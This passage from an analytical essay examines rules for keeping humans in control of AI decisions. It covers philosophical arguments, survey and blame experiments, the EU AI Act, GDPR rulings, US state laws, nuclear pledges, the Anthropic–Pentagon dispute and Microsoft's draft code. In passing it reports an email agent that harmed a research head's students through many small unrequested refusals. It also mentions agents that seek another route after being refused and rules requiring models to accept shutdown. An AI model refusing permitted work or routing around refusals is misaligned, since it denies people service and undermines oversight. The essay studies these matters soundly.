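Susienka's argument is about people who have duties to a particular person, such as a doctor to a patient or a judge to a defendant. They owe that person what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve because they are human moral agents. When a decision will change someone's life, Susienka thinks this respect requires more than a correct result. Someone has to understand what the decision means for the person affected, endorse it as their own and tell that person. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who reads out a program's result has only reported a decision, even if everyone agrees that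 she will be accountable for mistakes.

Susienka thinks the people who hand over their decisions lose something too. A judge who applies the law to one person after another has to keep asking whether the punishments it prescribes are right. If programs did this work, judges and citizens might stop asking, and might no longer feel responsible for their society's decisions.

Susienka thinks letting judges override the program would not be enough. She expects that they would rarely do so, and that the program would distance them from the people they judge.

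One of her supporting claims goes too far, though her argument about recognition doesn't need it. She objects that a program judges a man by statistics about people like him, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". But a doctor who recommends an operation also relies on what happened to similar patients, and would be reckless not to.

The harder problem is that people may make more mistakes than AI. Suppose judges get 10 bail decisions in 100 wrong and a program gets 5 wrong. Among 1,000 defendants, keeping the judges would mean 50 more mistakes, and some of those would put people in jail who should have gone home. Susienka doesn't say how many extra mistakes she would accept for the sake of recognition. And a judge who hurries through forty hearings in a morning may not give the defendants much recognition. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option,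 and she would not necessarily stop a defendant who has experienced prejudice from choosing an AI judge. She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, probably those about liberty, health and relationships, and leaves its exact limits to public debate.

### Experiments that people can stop

Under each of the rules so far, people must judge a system before they use it. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, doubts that they can know enough by then. Some unintended harms come from carelessness, but others come from facts nobody could have known or depend on choices nobody has made yet. Van de Poel thinks AI is especially prone to the harms that care can't prevent, because some systems adapt their behaviour in use. For example, a hospital could design a triage program to be fair and find a year later that it no longer is.

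Van de Poel therefore treats the introduction of AI as an experiment in society, and asks whether the experiment is acceptable. People must be able to monitor how the system changes, understand why, hold someone accountable and reverse the change. He calls requirements such as transparency, accountability, adaptability and reversibility "meta-values", because they apply to how a system develops over time. Engineers should build them in so that the system can't lose them. For example, a system could store earlier versions of itself so that people can restore them. His meta-values don't include fairness or the avoidance of harm, because what counts as fair or harmful varies more with the context and may change. He would deal with those in the design of each system.

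Engineers usually try to make machines foolproof. For example, a chainsaw may run only while the user presses a switch that keeps both hands on the saw. Van de Poel approves of that switch but warns against making AI that foolproof, because people need to be able to step in when a system develops in a way that nobody expected.

Van de Poel's proposal suits systems whose makers keep changing them, and it would help even with a program that doesn't learn by itself but that the company replaces every few months. He requires only that people can reverse the system's development, and he considers it unrealistic to require that all its consequences be reversible. This leaves a large gap for bail, because even though a court can restore last month's version of the program in minutes, it can't give a man back the weeks he has spent in jail.

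Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot came close to what van de Poel recommends, but the Participation Council had objected to the experiment itself. Van de Poel calls for rules and institutions to make such experiments responsible, and whoever writes those rules must decide whether the people affected may refuse to take part.

### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks from nine areas of life, and each respondent saw one random task from each area, which produced 2,601 sets of answers. For each task, respondents said how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

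The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Medicine (1.95) and workplace tasks (1.96) were close to 2, or "a moderate amount". Respondents wanted to hand over the entire task in about a quarter of the answers on communication, and none of it in nearly a third of those on mental health. They wanted more automation where they trusted the AI, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, and less where they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for the other factors.

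They conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming" it. Their count of the written answers only partly supports this conclusion. About two-thirds of the answers asked for help or collaboration and nearly half asked the AI to carry out the task, but only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule. Many respondents may have taken that right for granted. Those who wanted no AI were not asked the question.

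The respondents were unusually familiar with AI and were judging imaginary agents. More importantly, they answered as the person delegating the work. The hiring task, for instance, was to review applicants and organise them for consideration, so the answers suggest how much of that work a recruiter might like to delegate, but not what an applicant would accept.

Experiments on blame give another reason not to rely on popular opinion alone. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports on two experiments with 780 participants, who read about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorise the system's decisions or only stepped in when necessary. Only removing her from the loop entirely made a large difference. When the system failed the tracking and tracing conditions, participants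 held the hospital's IT staff and board slightly more responsible, but they held the nurse no less responsible.

Other studies have had similar findings. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people tend to see a human as a significant cause of harm if she seems to have had even minimal control over the AI. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes an experiment in which participants mainly blamed the driver when a partly automated car crashed, although they recognised that the driver was less able to prevent it.

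People want somebody to have the final say and are quick to blame whoever has it. A hospital could satisfy both impulses by giving a nurse a button to approve each decision, but the button would not help her notice that a patient was in danger.

Preferences deserve most weight when people delegate their own affairs. If a woman wants an agent to cancel her unused subscriptions, hardly anyone else has reason to object. But even if most people were happy to let a program decide bail for others, the defendant might still have a right to a judge. Familiarity also affects preferences, since respondents who had already used AI for a task may have learned that it works well or may just have become used to it. Lawmakers still have reason to study these preferences, because people may not respect rules that seem arbitrary.

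### The rules applied to four cases

Many of the entries below extend a rule to a case its author did not consider, because few of these writers discuss all four cases.

| Rule | Bail | Tumour detection | Shortlisting applicants | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbins: only descriptive outputs | May state the chance of a missed court date, but not recommend jail | May mark a possible tumour | May list qualifications, but not name the best candidate | May follow explicit instructions, but not judge who deserves a reply |
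| Davidovic: purpose of control | If the purpose is consent, defendants must be able to challenge their scores | If the purpose is safety, use whatever division of work causes the least harm | Depends on whether the employer wants accuracy or a say for applicants | If the purpose is safety, the user must know when the agent tends to fail |
| Floridi and Robbins: envelopment | Acceptable within tested limits, if the function itself is acceptable | Acceptable for the kinds of scan and patient in the training data | Acceptable with fixed inputs, but not with open-ended searches of social media | May read anything if it can only save drafts |
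| Wang and colleagues: no decisions by prediction | No, unless the developers can justify it | Outside the rule if it finds tumours that already exist | No, if it predicts performance; outside the rule if it imitates recruiters | Mostly outside the rule |
| Susienka: bearing the moral weight | A judge must decide and tell the defendant | The program may read the scan, but a doctor must decide on treatment and tell the patient | For public debate to settle | Acceptable for routine mail |
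| Van de Poel: reversible experiments | A monitored trial, with a way back to earlier versions | The same, with checks for missed tumours after every change | The same, with checks for bias that develops in use | The same, so that the user can undo what the agent has learned |
| Preferences in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues | Not included | 1.95 out of 4 for medicine in general | 1.96 for workplace tasks in general | 2.37 for communication in general |

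None of the rules excludes tumour detection. A biopsy can confirm what the program finds, and the patient still has a doctor who decides what to do and explains it. But if the program also chose which patients should have surgery, Robbins would object that it was evaluating, and Susienka would object that nobody had taken responsibility for the choice.

The writers disagree most about bail. For Robbins, "20 per cent" describes a risk and the judge supplies the evaluation. Wang and colleagues reply, in effect, that the number matters because of what the court does with it, which can change the risk. They acknowledge that their objection weakens if the judge treats the number as one consideration among several. Susienka could accept the number on the same condition, provided the judge really makes the decision. To satisfy all three, a court would need evidence that the figure is accurate locally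 and improves judges' decisions, and it would have to give judges enough time to disagree with it.

In hiring, an employer could avoid either Robbins's objection or Wang and colleagues' by changing what the program learns. Robbins can accept a program that predicts each applicant's first-year sales, but Wang and colleagues oppose such systems. If the program instead learns from recruiters' past choices, it doesn't predict the future, so Wang and colleagues' definition no longer covers it. Robbins would reject it, though, because it evaluates people by standards that nobody has written down. A program that applies the employer's written criteria avoids both objections. It might give two points for a relevant qualification and one for each year of experience, up to five. If simple formulas do as well in hiring as they have in other tasks, the employer would lose little accuracy. When Abigail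 and April get the same score, Herbert has to choose between them and can tell April why.

The research head's email agent harmed her students through many small refusals. It still looks harmless under the rules that protect people from weighty decisions, because no single refusal would have counted as high-stakes. Survey respondents were also fairly willing to delegate communication. Envelopment restricts the agent most, because it limits what the agent can do however trivial the message seems. The research head could let it send the kinds of reply she has specified, such as accepting a meeting when she is free, and have it leave every refusal in her drafts folder.

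## Laws and company rules that exclude some outputs from the start

A rule that keeps an agent's refusals in the drafts folder binds only one research head, but lawmakers can set such limits for everybody. They can forbid an output or a use regardless of human supervision, or allow it on condition that people oversee it. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, does both. Article 5 lists forbidden practices, and Article 14 describes the human oversight that "high-risk" systems need.

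The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore leaves out intelligence agencies that label people as terrorists and armies that let software choose targets, which are the cases Robbins worries about most.

### What Article 5 forbids

Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to the guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

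| Forbidden practice | Main limit on the ban | What the ban depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if significant harm results or is likely | The effect |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Only if significant harm results or is likely | The effect |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | Only without that person's explicit consent | The output |
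| Making child sexual abuse material | Exception where national law permits it, as in some police work | The output |
| Scoring people by their social behaviour or character | Only if they suffer disproportionate treatment, or treatment in an unrelated context | What people do with the output |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality | The method |
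| Building face-recognition databases from scraped pictures | Only if the scraping is untargeted | The data |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Exception for medical and safety reasons | The output and the place |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from people's bodies or faces | Exception for some labelling of lawfully acquired data | The output and the data |
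| Identifying people at a distance in public places, in real time, for the police | Exceptions such as missing persons, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes | The place and the purpose |

García Majado (2025) explains in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that lawmakers banned the practices they thought nobody could use without endangering fundamental rights. Their list does not follow Robbins's line between describing and evaluating. A call centre may not use software that infers from an employee's voice that they are "angry", even though this output is descriptive by the rough test, since a strict manager and a lenient one could agree on what would make it true. The same call centre may use software that outputs "best candidate", which is plainly evaluative.

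The ban on social scoring is closer to Robbins's view, because a social score is a judgement of a whole person. But the ban applies only when somebody treats people badly because of the score.

### Two ways around the ban on predicting crime

The ban in *Article 5*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers predictions "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. It does not cover software that supports a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

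Police may not use a program that rates a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts. If detectives have found his fingerprints at a break-in, they may use software to help assess whether he was involved. The law firm Freshfields describes the rule's aim as judging people on what they have done. The rule resembles Robbins's demand that analysts first state a reasonable suspicion.

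The police cannot escape the ban just by calling the program's output advice, because they must already have facts about a crime. The word "solely" is the weaker point, because a developer might add another kind of information and argue that the prediction no longer rests on profiling alone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the provision leaves other kinds of crime prediction lawful. Because the ban depends on what a prediction is based on, it is also hard to enforce against an opaque neural network.

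### Why banning an output can require control

The two bans on sexual images have the form that Robbins recommends, because each names an output and excludes it regardless of how much supervision there is. But nobody used his distinction to decide what to ban, since a fake photograph is not an evaluation of anybody.

Excluding an output is rarely difficult with specialised software. If engineers give a camera only the labels "man" and "black bag", it cannot output "suspicious". Excluding one kind of picture from an image generator is harder because it can produce almost any picture, so its makers have no list of outputs to remove that kind from.

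The regulation forbids a company to sell a generator that it built to make such images. It also forbids the sale if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. Suggested measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and responding to reports of misuse. A user breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

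Excluding an output from a general model therefore requires controlling the model. Lawmakers can decide first that nobody should make these images, but they can't tell whether a given generator complies without examining its safeguards. This counts against a strict version of the claim that the choice of outputs comes first, but it isn't a reason to avoid making that choice.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

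The Act treats software as high-risk if it serves certain purposes, including hiring, credit scoring, welfare, policing and the courts, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. Such software may produce evaluative outputs as long as people can oversee it.

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

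These duties describe what overseers must be able to do, but they don't specify how many errors overseers must catch. A hospital could train its staff about automation bias, install a stop button and still find that nobody notices the program's mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the choice between cheap checklists, which may not show whether oversight works, and expensive experiments, which have to suit each context. Overseers often do poorly in experiments, so a completed checklist alone would be weak evidence that oversight works.

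A more specific rule covers software that identifies people at a distance from their face or body. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though both may well make the same mistake if the picture is blurred. The police and border authorities, which have the most use for such software, need not follow the rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

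The article is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires oversight "during the period in which they are in use". Baum and colleagues argue that a normative agenda can still meet this requirement, because the agenda states when the agent must stop and call a person.

High-risk systems were originally to meet these duties from August 2026, or August 2027 for regulated products. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the amendments postponed both dates:

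- Systems on the list of high-risk purposes, such as a program that shortlists applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027.
- Regulated products, such as many programs that detect tumours, must comply from 2 August 2028.
- Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

An employer could therefore buy hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years without the oversight that Article 14 describes. The maker could also keep selling the same model as long as it did not change the design.

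A provider cannot avoid Article 14 by calling an output advice, because the article expressly mentions systems that give people information or recommendations. However, Article 6 exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for somebody's assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, and must document it and register the system. Since the 2026 amendments, the register entry no longer has to include a short summary of the provider's grounds. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, so most hiring and credit software should stay within the rules. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission is drafting guidelines on the classification.

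### When a credit score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

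The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have a computer recommend a decision and a clerk sign it. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-reporting company. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

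The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had not made the decision.

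The ruling makes an output's legal status depend on what its recipients do with it, so an output can't be judged by its wording alone. A probability of default is about as descriptive as a prediction can be, and Robbins's rule would allow it. But if every bank refuses people based on a fixed cutoff, calculating the probability in practice decides who is refused. Amsterdam's label "worth investigating" might have raised the same problem if the employees who checked each flag had nearly always followed it.

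The court did not say how closely a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank could give its clerks the time and information to disagree with the score, which would be a real improvement. It could also encourage them to overrule the score now and then to make its refusals look less automatic. The European experiment with recruiters and bankers showed that people can overrule software often and still pass on its bias.

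In February 2025 the court also ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The company behind such a check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and handing over a complex formula is not enough. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result may be a sufficient explanation. A customer might then learn that a longer stay at one address would have raised her score, but not why moving house should count against her.

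The European Commission has since proposed to loosen Article 22, so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

### US state laws on insurers and therapists

Some American states reserve certain decisions for professionals. Under a California law in effect since January 2025, software used by health insurers "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that a treatment is unnecessary, and they must first consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

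The law still allows software to approve a treatment. Deciding that a treatment is medically necessary takes as much judgment as deciding that it isn't, so the law distinguishes the two decisions by the stakes for the patient. This is sensible if a wrong denial does more harm than a wrong approval, which mostly costs the insurer money.

A law of this kind does little if the physician signs without reviewing the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a simple matching program to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That amounts to 100 hours in total, whereas five minutes per request would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment and therefore did not deny anyone care.

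Other states worded their laws with this danger in mind. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from letting an automated system make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial personally and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The Texas rule is harder to avoid by calling the system's output advice, though officials will have to decide when a suggestion becomes part of a decision. The Arizona rule lets a medical director rely heavily on the software as long as she can cite something else as well.

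In August 2025, Illinois went further and banned anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and, with a client's consent, some other support. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

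The law also bars therapists from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. Like the EU's workplace ban, this rule excludes a descriptive output. But the ban on therapeutic conversation is closer to Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapists than to Robbins's worry about missing reasons, because it applies even if everything the chatbot tells the client is sound.

The law is also easy to avoid, because it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and a company can market its chatbot as a companion or a wellness coach. Nevada's law of the same year forbids providers to present an AI system as able to give mental health care. Neither law can do much when someone tells a general chatbot that he can't go on.

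### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Some governments have pledged to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia joined neither statement. Both are political commitments rather than laws, so no court can enforce them and a later government can drop them.

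These commitments depend on the stakes and the kind of act, and no gain in accuracy would release the governments from them. The American and Chinese presidents spoke only of the decision, but the three Western powers also included the actions that inform it, which is an important difference.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system's report was purely descriptive, with no evaluation or recommendation, but it could have led to nuclear war.

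Robbins prefers descriptive outputs partly because people can check them, but a president with only a few minutes before missiles arrive cannot check much, and may freely make a decision based on a false report. A promise that covers only the final decision does not prevent this. The Western wording addresses this problem better, but human "involvement" in a warning system could mean anything from analyzing the warning independently to passing it on.

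### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic tried to exclude two uses by contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion, reports that the company loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on 26 February.

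Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. Better models would weaken that objection, but they would strengthen his objection to mass surveillance, which was that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a picture of anybody's life and that the law had not caught up.

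The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that no company should dictate how it made operational decisions. This is a serious argument, because an elected government answers to voters for how it fights, while a supplier can change its terms whenever it likes, as Anthropic had already done. But "any lawful use" leaves everything to the law, and there is little law on either use. The UN talks have produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons, and senior American officials could waive the Pentagon's own limits.

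In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached opposite results:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government's measures were "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).
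- In Washington, an appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. It was applying a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, and found that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. The judges have been deciding how far the government may act against a supplier that refuses its terms, which does not settle who should set the limits.

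Neither limit depends on whether the output is evaluative. Surveillance consists largely of descriptions, such as where a woman was on Tuesday and whom she phoned. Robbins's rule would allow each of these, but the harm comes from collecting millions of them, so nobody can avoid the surveillance ban by calling the results advice. The weapons ban is much easier to avoid. As worded in the opinion, it would not obviously stop an officer from asking Claude for a list of targets and approving them one by one, which is how the Israeli officers described their work with Lavender.

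### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

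These rules govern how a model behaves once it has a task. They would help with agents that respond to a refusal by looking for another route to the same goal. Calling an output "advice" would not weaken the rules, because they apply regardless of what the model produces. But a model could obey them all, stopping whenever it is told to, and still label travellers "suspicious". Whoever uses the model would have to decide whether it should apply that label.
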